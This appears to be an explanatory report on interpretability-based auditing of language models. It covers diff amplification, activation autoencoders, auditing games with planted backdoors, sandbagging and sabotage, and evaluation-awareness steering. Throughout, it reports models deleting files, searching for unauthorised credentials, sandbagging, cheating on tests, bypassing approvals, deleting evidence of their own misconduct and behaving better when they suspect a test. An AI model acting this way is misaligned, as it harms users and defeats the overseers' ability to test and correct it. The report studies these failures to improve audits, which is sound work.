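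*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, applied model diff amplification to a small Llama model that the researchers had trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts without amplification and once in 30 with it. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, but only about 90 amplified ones.

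Amplification also helped reveal a backdoor. Goodfire tested a model that was supposed to repeat a hateful phrase only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 ordinary samples and one in 50 amplified ones. The higher rate would alert a tester who didn't know about the trigger. But this backdoor was slightly imperfect, and Goodfire notes that a perfect one would never produce the phrase without the trigger.

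When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the amplified model's responses more often included remarks that it was being tested, consistent with the diffing results. Its responses were also blunter when users had their facts wrong. Anthropic suggests that this bluntness came from training against flattery and could become rudeness if developers took that training too far.

An amplified rate is much higher than the real one by design, so an assessor cannot enter "one in 30" in a risk estimate. The method also can't find a fault that is present on both sides of the comparison, because the two sets of scores then agree and there is no difference to amplify. Model diffing has the same limitation, which matters in practice because Anthropic found that many of Mythos Preview's overly aggressive behaviours were already present before post-training.

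*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies a related method to the weights. It reports that the changes from retraining are concentrated in a few directions, and that keeping only the dominant direction helps isolate an implanted behaviour.

### Descriptions in words

With natural language autoencoders, investigators can read about an activation without first looking up a feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser, *V*, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor, *R*, keeps only the copy's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original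 activation, and tries to rebuild it. Training reduces

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

The idea is that if another model can recover the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. But the formula does not require the description to be readable, and in early experiments some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Both models therefore first train on summaries of ordinary text. The verbaliser learns to produce a summary from the activation at the end of a passage, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

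Then they train the two together. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the true activations from the descriptions. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting from normal language. The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The summaries alone give 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the figure only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning and not in a hidden code.

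The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The pattern was similar in five transcripts, each with a different language, and the descriptions almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

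The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, so they searched the training data and found such examples. Outcome testing had revealed the problem, but the descriptions suggested where to look for its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone using a method that only answers questions would have thought to ask the right one.

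Investigators can also test a description by steering. They edit the text, have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steer the model along the difference. In a poem where Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", steering with a description edited to refer to a mouse changed the rhyme in about half the attempts. Because the descriptions often contain invented details, the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens. The descriptions also take a lot of compute to generate. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript, and a long session with a coding agent can easily exceed that.

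### From a lead to a hazard log

A feature found by any of these methods is only a lead, because a hazard also needs a route to harm. For example, a feature for insecure code should be active when the coding agent reviews someone else's insecure code. Even a feature that is active during a bad action may not be helping to cause it. When Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had not been given, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic steered strongly towards this feature, the model searched for credentials less often, because it stopped and refused the task as unsafe. Steering away from the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered the idea and tried ordinary methods instead. An engineer who deleted the feature because of its label could have removed part of what makes the model refuse.

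To turn a lead into a hazard, an assessor has to connect it to a behaviour, a situation and a loss. Anthropic's study of destructive actions in coding sessions provides most of what an assessor needs to do this for the coding agent. The actions included overwriting another developer's branch (a separate line of work in a repository) and deleting files the user had not mentioned. Anthropic cut the transcripts off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there many times. The model was less likely to take destructive actions when it first wrote out some reasoning.

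Anthropic then steered the model with directions taken from stories about characters in different emotional states, and from text written in the style of different personalities. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less and take more destructive actions. Directions for frustration and paranoia, and for "cautious" or "perfectionist" personalities, had the opposite effect. In sessions without steering, the model's activity along these directions showed the same pattern just before a destructive action. Anthropic believes these behaviours are much rarer and milder in the final version.

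Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard, its suspected cause and what they have done about it. An entry based on this finding might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Mechanism (suspected) | The agent acts on an obstacle without first reasoning about the risk. Steering experiments on another model support this, but nobody has yet checked it in this agent. |
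| Trigger | A locked file, a rejected change or a vague request to tidy up, in a folder that holds a colleague's unfinished work |
| Possible harm | Permanent loss of work that has no backup; severity ranges from an abandoned experiment to the only copy of the billing system |
| Confirming behavioural test | Cut past sessions off just before a deletion or overwrite, let the agent continue many times on disposable copies, and compare the rate of damage with and without written reasoning first |
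| Safeguard | Work on a disposable copy; block mass deletion and overwriting of other people's branches; require the agent to list the affected files and their owners before it deletes anything |
| Status | Lead, until the test produces damage |

If the agent damages work in the test, the company can list the hazard as confirmed. It still won't know how often the damage would occur in ordinary use, because it chose the sessions for being dangerous. If the agent does no damage, the suspected mechanism may not apply to this model, or the test sessions may have left out the trigger. The disposable copy and the block would protect colleagues' work even if the suspected mechanism is wrong. The requirement to list the files depends more on the mechanism being right, so the company should test whether it reduces the damage before relying on it.

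## Do internal methods find planted hazards in blind tests?

If investigators find nothing wrong with a real model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or they missed the fault. To avoid this problem, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the second. Researchers call this blind experiment an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

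For the coding agent, a company could train some copies to overwrite one colleague's files, mix them with unaltered copies, and give them all to its auditors. Without the unaltered copies, an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging every model. To measure what interpretability adds, the company would also need auditors who see only the models' outputs. These auditors would need to use the best output-only method for the comparison to be fair, since an assessor could always use that method instead of interpretability.

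### Model internals or training data?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the automated systems that grade a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The list included harmless preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, and harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

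Three of the four teams found the planted aim. The team that failed had only black-box access and no training data, while the others had both the weights and the data. The result shows that more access helped, but not whether the weights, the data or both made the difference.

Experiments with automated auditors have since separated the two. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop it. The researchers considered both interpretability and data search key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, which included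 the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text that left them out. The autoencoder may have been mainly a way to search the training data, which would not help an assessor find a fault that the data doesn't state explicitly.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then repeated the game with tools trained only on generic text. Without access to any training data, an agent that could read descriptions of the activations identified the hidden aim in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the descriptions did so in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders had features for single quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the belief that connected them. The descriptions sometimes included the fictional study's name.

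Agents didn't need the descriptions when they could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. They searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and searched there. In that case the descriptions helped again.

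This is the clearest gain from internals in any of these games, although the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The scoring may also have favored the method. To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its habits as documented biases of reward models, and the researchers had added a grading rule that credited evidence of this from internals. The descriptions did not significantly increase the number of quirks agents found. Without the descriptions, an assessor worried about the missing medical advice would have been about as likely to notice it, but less likely to learn where it came from.

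### Many models and many tools

Results from a single target are weak evidence about which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or flattering users. They planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They also trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions.

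The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and in each of them a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target:

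- 58.0% when the target continued raw text outside the chat format
- 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message instead of its own
- 51.6% when the tool forced the opening words of its reply

Without the helper model, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

No white-box tool did as well as these three overall. White-box tools were most useful on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their evasiveness by imitation. On those models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models whose training had penalised confessions, agents with white-box tools scored between 3 and 4 points lower than agents with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty hurt results in every setting, partly because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

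Some individual results were much better. Agents detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With two of the black-box tools, they detected it in 15 runs each.

### Clues that investigators do not use

A tool can produce the right clue without changing the outcome of the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One target model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the auditing agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

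Outcome-only tools have the same problem. Agents that could have the target continue raw text never tried it in two thirds of runs. Agents that received summaries of earlier test conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. But internal evidence needs more preparation. The raw output of the sparse autoencoders and activation oracles was too long and noisy for the agent to use until the researchers filtered it in several stages.

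A tool's accuracy when tested alone therefore overstates what it will add to an audit. The gap may shrink as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than the agents available at the end of 2026. But people can also fail to use good evidence, as they did in a game at the UK AI Security Institute.

### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

The institute's game was about sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do during a test. An assessor who relies on the test will then underestimate the harm the model could cause. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team investigating them. The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify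 the sandbagging models, and then another 80 in which it could also retrain them.

The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and it classified one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging, and it recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like genuine errors.

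Probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks, where reading transcripts had failed, but they also gave false alarms on the double negatives. The blue team could not tell which warnings to believe and gave the probes little weight, although Taylor and colleagues conclude that relying on them would have somewhat improved its predictions.

**Further training.** Retraining a model on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. With this method, the blue team caught the sandbagger it had recommended and cleared one benign model. But the team lost confidence in its correct verdict on the other sandbagger, because it ran out of time to retrain that model on the one task where the model was underperforming. The team's final score was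 two out of five. Retraining requires white-box access, but the evidence it produces is still a change in test scores.

The game involved five models and one blue team, so it cannot provide reliable detection rates, but it shows that outcome tests can fail badly against a model trained to look weak.

Audits without internal evidence can also succeed when a model does not hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to avoid detection. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of these models and for each of two benign ones. A human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours without internal evidence.

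The agent's reports and scores pointed to only one saboteur. The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but it dropped the flags when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Better handling of the outputs was enough here, and a company with a limited budget might reasonably try that before paying for interpretability.

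### The gain over outcome-only methods

| Game | Best outcome-only result | Result with internals or retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues: hidden aim, four human teams | The one black-box team failed | Three of three teams succeeded, with training data as well | Positive, but mixed with the effect of the data |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: the same aim, automated agents, no training data | Under 3% | 12–15% with descriptions of activations | At least 9 points |
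| Sheshadri and colleagues: all 56 models | 58.0% | Below 51.6% for every white-box tool | A loss of more than 6 points |
| Sheshadri and colleagues: the models where white-box tools helped most | 86.6% | 46.9%, average of five white-box tools | A loss of about 40 points |
| Taylor and colleagues: sandbagging | One of five models correct, with probes available but given little weight | Two of five after retraining | One model; no separate score for probes |
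| Treutlein and colleagues: open sabotage | Five of five correct | Not tried | None possible |

The positive results come from faults that the model had learned to conceal and that ordinary questioning seldom exposed, which is where one would expect internal methods to help most. Concealment alone does not explain when these methods work, however, because *AuditBench* also tested concealed faults and found that white-box tools did not outperform other tools.

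### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The most important hazards in a deployed system are not planted, and they may be harder to find than planted ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that grows out of ordinary training may be more spread out. If so, success in blind tests is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work in a real audit, a limitation that Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

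The most direct evidence comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which studied behaviours that nobody had planted. The researchers ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an agent pick out surprising responses and look for the cause by editing the prompts. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The error appeared in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused it.

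The researchers then gave a second agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of these tools improved the predictions for either model in the main experiment. Using other developers' models as the predicting agent made no difference, and neither did a night of automated tuning by Claude Fable 5. A more capable agent does not seem to be enough to close the gap.

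Karvonen and colleagues explain the contrast with planted faults by saying that a planted fault often shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. If a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that never came up in the conversation. If the coding agent overwrites a colleague's branch because it met a locked file, descriptions of its activations would probably mention the lock and the overwriting, as the session log does, but not that one led to the other. In the experiment, the descriptions included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

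Karvonen and colleagues also question whether interpretability tools are needed to suggest causes. They found that Claude Opus could guess, from a description of the behaviour alone, that faulty training data caused the replies in Russian. A lead from an interpretability tool is weaker evidence for the tool's value if a language model could have guessed it for a few cents, even if nobody thought to ask at the time.

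This experiment differs from the auditing games in other ways besides the origin of the faults. In most games the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas here the agent already knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. The tools could only read activations, because steering would have come close to running the experiment itself. Every behaviour was one that a change to the prompt could explain, so anyone with black-box access could have tried the edit.

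*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of a model with a planted fault depends strongly on how the model was trained. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in a clinical setting. Among models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about the bias through one white-box tool (a correlation of −0.40). This supports the suspicion that crudely planted faults are easier to detect. But among models with a racial bias, those that were more accurate at their task revealed more (+0.49), so assessors have no simple correction to apply.

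Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, which people rarely try to hide. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team directly trained the models to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might reveal this in its chain of thought, though it might also adapt to resist detection.

One defence of planted faults, made in the benchmark paper *Pando* (2026), is that a tool that struggles in a simple and favourable setting is unlikely to solve a real audit. *Pando* uses models trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields according to a planted rule, and compares how well agents can predict new decisions with and without white-box tools. The argument is sound for tools that fail on easy targets, but it does not apply to a game in which a red team made the target unusually hard.

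Testing on planted faults also works less well for ranking tools than for judging a single tool. The leading black-box tool in *AuditBench* has the target model continue raw text, which suits models trained on documents. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and penalized for confessing, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Planted faults may therefore make outcome-only methods look better than they are, too. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways, because nobody knows which way produces models most like a future model with a natural fault.

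An assessor can use these games to choose between tools and find weaknesses in an audit, but should not take 15% or 58% as the chance of catching a hazard that arose naturally. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result most worrying for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it.

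## Can internal evidence show whether test results will hold in use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two releases of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic gives an example from a simulated pharmacy. A prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin was about to go to automatic dispensing, with no pharmacist on duty. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the test was probably measuring, and decided to alert someone without intervening. The decision may well be right, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do with a real prescription, because the model thought it was being tested.

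Recognising a test can also spoil it as a measure of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark, which tests the ability to find hard-to-find facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. Saying that a model "suspects" a test means only that its text or activations represent the situation as a test.

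### How suspicion biases a failure rate

Let *q* be the share of sessions in which a model suspects a test. If it fails at a rate *r*₁ in those sessions and *r*₀ in the others, its overall failure rate is a weighted average:

failure rate = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₀

The formula is the same for tests and for real use, but *q* is usually higher in tests. Take the sessions in which the coding agent can reach a colleague's unfinished work. Suppose it damages that work in 1 of every 100,000 such sessions when it suspects a test, and in 10 of every 100,000 when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of test sessions, testers will measure

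0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

damaging sessions per 100,000. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real sessions, the rate in use is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55

The company has 400,000 such sessions a year, so the tests predict about 8 damaging sessions and the company gets about 38. Subtracting one average from the other gives the size of the error:

rate in use − rate in tests = (*q* in tests − *q* in use) × (*r*₀ − *r*₁)

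The test result holds in use if the model suspects it is being tested about as often in real sessions as in tests, or if it behaves nearly the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

Tests can also overstate risk. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that when six models met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, all six succeeded less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* gives one possible reason, which is that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences.

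To find *r*₀ − *r*₁, an assessor needs to measure the model's suspicion and then change it while keeping the scenario the same. Internal evidence could help with both. Comparing failure rates between test transcripts where the model is suspicious and those where it isn't is not enough, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion tend to be the most extreme, and a model might fail more or less often in those anyway.

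### Measuring suspicion

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In Anthropic's automated audit, one model puts another through invented scenarios and a third scores the results. Anthropic reports in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model remarked on the artificial setting, or refused because of it, in about 13% of audit transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 16.6% of the institute's own scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the model outright to tell tests from real use, it did no better than earlier models. The model may therefore have become more likely to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them.

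Developers can't easily remove a model's awareness of being tested by filtering its training data. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher says that awareness still rose after transcripts showing it were removed from one stage of training. Awareness can also be high enough to stop an assessment. According to the review *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the outside tester Apollo Research saw so much of it in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

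For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures of whether the model suspected a test, none of which depended on the model bringing it up. Two used the activations at 300 tokens from each transcript. For the first, researchers built probes from pairs of prompts, such as one that describes a test and one that describes an ordinary conversation, and compared the scores with those from staff's real coding sessions. For the second, an activation verbaliser described each activation, and a grader counted the descriptions that mentioned a test. For the third, researchers asked the model at the end of the transcript how likely it was that the session had been artificial. Anthropic notes that this question may itself create some of the suspicion it measures.

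All three measures gave higher scores to audit transcripts than to real sessions, and higher scores to scenarios that another model had rated as more suspicious. But they correlated only weakly with one another. They disagreed most about audits that started from real coding sessions, which the probes scored about the same as real use and the other two measures scored markedly higher. An assessor using only the probes would have concluded that these audits look like real work to the model. Anthropic does not know whether the measures capture different kinds of awareness or are just noisy, so nobody can yet estimate *q* reliably.

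The measures are more useful for comparing sets of tests. Audits based on real coding sessions made models less suspicious than fully invented ones did. This gives the company with the coding agent another reason to replay its own past sessions. More realism may not remove all suspicion, though. In one audit scenario, the agent finds a note from an earlier copy of itself about ways to undermine the security of its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in. A model might suspect a test even if this really happened. The test would then still be representative, because its high *q* would match the *q* in use. Anthropic has no comparable real emergencies to check this against.

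### The steering test

To estimate the effect of suspicion on behaviour, researchers can suppress it and run the same evaluation again:

1. They find a direction for suspicion, either by subtracting the activations for an ordinary conversation from those for a test, or by choosing a sparse autoencoder feature such as "fake or suspicious content".
2. They rerun the evaluation while pushing the model's activations away from that direction.
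3. They check that the model mentions tests less often, and count how often it now misbehaves.
4. They repeat the run with unrelated directions of the same size. If these increase misbehaviour just as much, the cause is probably the disturbance and not the loss of suspicion.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not misbehaved at all in three sets of invented scenarios.

| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate with suspicion suppressed |
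|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied temptations to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the first set, most steering directions raised the rate of misaligned actions to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero. Steering with ten random features reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the effect did not come only from disturbing the model. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 prompts would give an upper bound of 3%. The strongest steering results were almost three times higher, so an assessor who quoted that bound for real use would be unknowingly relying on the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

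Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5's highest rate was below the 11% that Claude Sonnet 4 reached without it. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but that later training had also improved the model in ways that did not.

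Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering. It sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 prompts in the first set and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining responses, the activity of the suspicion features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Unspoken suspicion seems to have influenced behaviour somewhat in these scenarios, but most of the variation came from something else.

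The evidence for Mythos 5 is less clear. Anthropic chose 200 audit scenarios in which mentions of a test were relatively common, and used three directions for suspicion and five controls, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Only one of the three suspicion directions significantly reduced mentions of a test and increased misaligned behaviour. It came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. The controls changed misaligned behaviour by a comparable or smaller amount, so disturbance is harder to rule out as the cause than it was for Sonnet 4.5.

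With suspicion suppressed, Mythos 5 more often accepted permission that it could not verify and bypassed approval steps. These kinds of misbehaviour increased most, and they are relevant to the coding agent. The model often identified the problem in its written reasoning before it went ahead. Anthropic suggests that suspicion may affect whether the model acts on a concern more than whether it notices one. Self-preservation, power-seeking and help with weapons remained rare in every run.

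These estimates may not carry over to other developers' models. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* describes steering several open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness. It reports that steering significantly affected safety, but that the effect differed between models.

### Awareness of a grader

A model can also adapt to the automated graders that score its work during training. If it has learned to do something only because a grader is present, it may stop once it is in use. Anthropic investigated this in coding exercises with a non-final version of Mythos 5.

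A verbaliser described the activations at 50 random tokens from each exercise. Another model then judged whether the descriptions mentioned a grader and, if so, whether the model under study was only noting the grader or adapting its work to please it. Noting was more common, and adapting occurred almost only in exercises that Anthropic had already classified as easy to exploit. The model almost never wrote about the grader, and a monitor that read its reasoning flagged far fewer exercises than the verbaliser did. Verbalisers can invent details, so Anthropic checked the results with probes, which gave higher scores to the transcripts the verbaliser had flagged. Sparse autoencoders did not detect grader awareness.

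When steered against grader awareness, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it had followed the user's instructions. Its training reward also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. Grader awareness was low in staff's real sessions. Together, these findings are unusually complete evidence that some trained behaviour will not fully carry over to use, because they cover both the internal state's effect on behaviour and how often it occurs in training and in use. The habits are superficial, however, and Anthropic saw no serious misbehaviour when it suppressed grader awareness.

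When Anthropic rewrote the training prompts to look more like real requests, the habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Awareness therefore explains only part of the habits, and other features of the prompts must also have encouraged them.

### An investigator and a judge

Trends are hard to follow from one system card to the next because the measurements have changed quickly. For Claude Mythos Preview, *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's probes found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in the audit, most of them unspoken. By November 2026, Anthropic was scoring whole transcripts. An investigator model with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the internal readings show no sign of evaluation awareness, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness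 has no connection to anything the model does, and 6 or more means the readings connect it to a specific choice or action.

By this measure, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in a critical post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make it unclear even how common awareness is, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction.

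The second objection is serious, because 43% can't be used as any term in the weighted average. It differs from *q* because it leaves out transcripts where the model suspected a test but the judge saw no link to a choice. It also differs from *r*₀ − *r*₁, because the model might have made the same choice without the suspicion, and the score does not record whether the choice was better or worse. The links the judge infers from internal readings also need checking, because such readings did not help agents judge causes in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment. Rerunning the high-scoring scenarios with the suspicion suppressed, and reporting how many choices changed, would come closer to what an assessor needs.

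### Telling the model that it is in a test

Evaluators can also study the effect without looking inside the model, by telling it about the test and seeing what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line at the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so this result is some evidence on the question that the 43% leaves open.

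If the line reduced cheating only by raising suspicion, the fall in cheating equals the rise in *q* multiplied by *r*₀ − *r*₁. Since *q* can't rise by more than 1, *r*₀ − *r*₁ must be at least 27 percentage points for Fable 5.2 in this environment, ignoring sampling error. The minimum for Fable 5.1 is 4 points, but the true difference could be larger if that model already suspected a test without the line. On a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. Because one line changed Fable 5.2's behaviour so much, its lower cheating rate could be partly due to recognising the tests. But the experiment took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and its author calls the results very tentative.

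Hsu and Arnesen ran a similar experiment and got a different result. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing changed their success rate substantially, upwards if the stated objective was correct and downwards if it was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong objective unprompted also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. The two experiments may be compatible, because peralice's line described the benchmark as measuring agent behaviour, which hints at the objective. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, a probe for "this is a test" could be perfectly accurate and still predict little about what the model will do. Researchers would need to identify what the model thinks the test is measuring, which a single direction may not capture.

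Adding a sentence to a prompt can easily make a model more suspicious that it is being tested, but making it less suspicious is harder, because an assurance that the scenario is real may itself look suspicious. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues instead rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary use, using a probe on a Llama model to score how much each prompt looked like a test, and gave both versions to other models (see *where we are on evaluation awareness*). Deception fell by an average of 25.49% on the rewritten prompts, so the original tests had also made the models look worse than they would in use. This method needs internal access to only one model, but it removes only clues in the wording and format, and would not help if the scenario itself revealed that it was a test.

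### Does a steered model still represent the deployed one?

Because the steered model is not the one deployed, its failure rate is a good estimate of *r*₀ only if steering removes the suspicion and changes nothing else that matters. In one Sonnet 4.5 scenario, the model worked for a company where files contained evidence of its own misconduct, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete them without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. With suspicion suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files, without any written reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic notes that the model normally reasons aloud before misbehaving in such scenarios. Unspoken suspicion may have caused the original refusal. It is also possible that steering made the model take every action available to it, or impaired its reasoning, in which case the steered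 rate would overstate the risk in use.

The direction from "conversation" to "test" may also affect how friendly and conversational a model is, according to a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that Anthropic cites and supports with its own experiments. Using several directions partly guards against this, since they are unlikely to share all the same side effects. Random directions control for general disturbance, but not for side effects specific to the direction being used.

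Steering can also lead an assessor to underestimate the risk. The model may stop mentioning a test but still suspect one, and researchers who check only for mentions would not notice. Checking the steered run with a second measure, such as a verbaliser, would help. *where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that models can learn to detect steering, so they could recognise the steered run as a test too.

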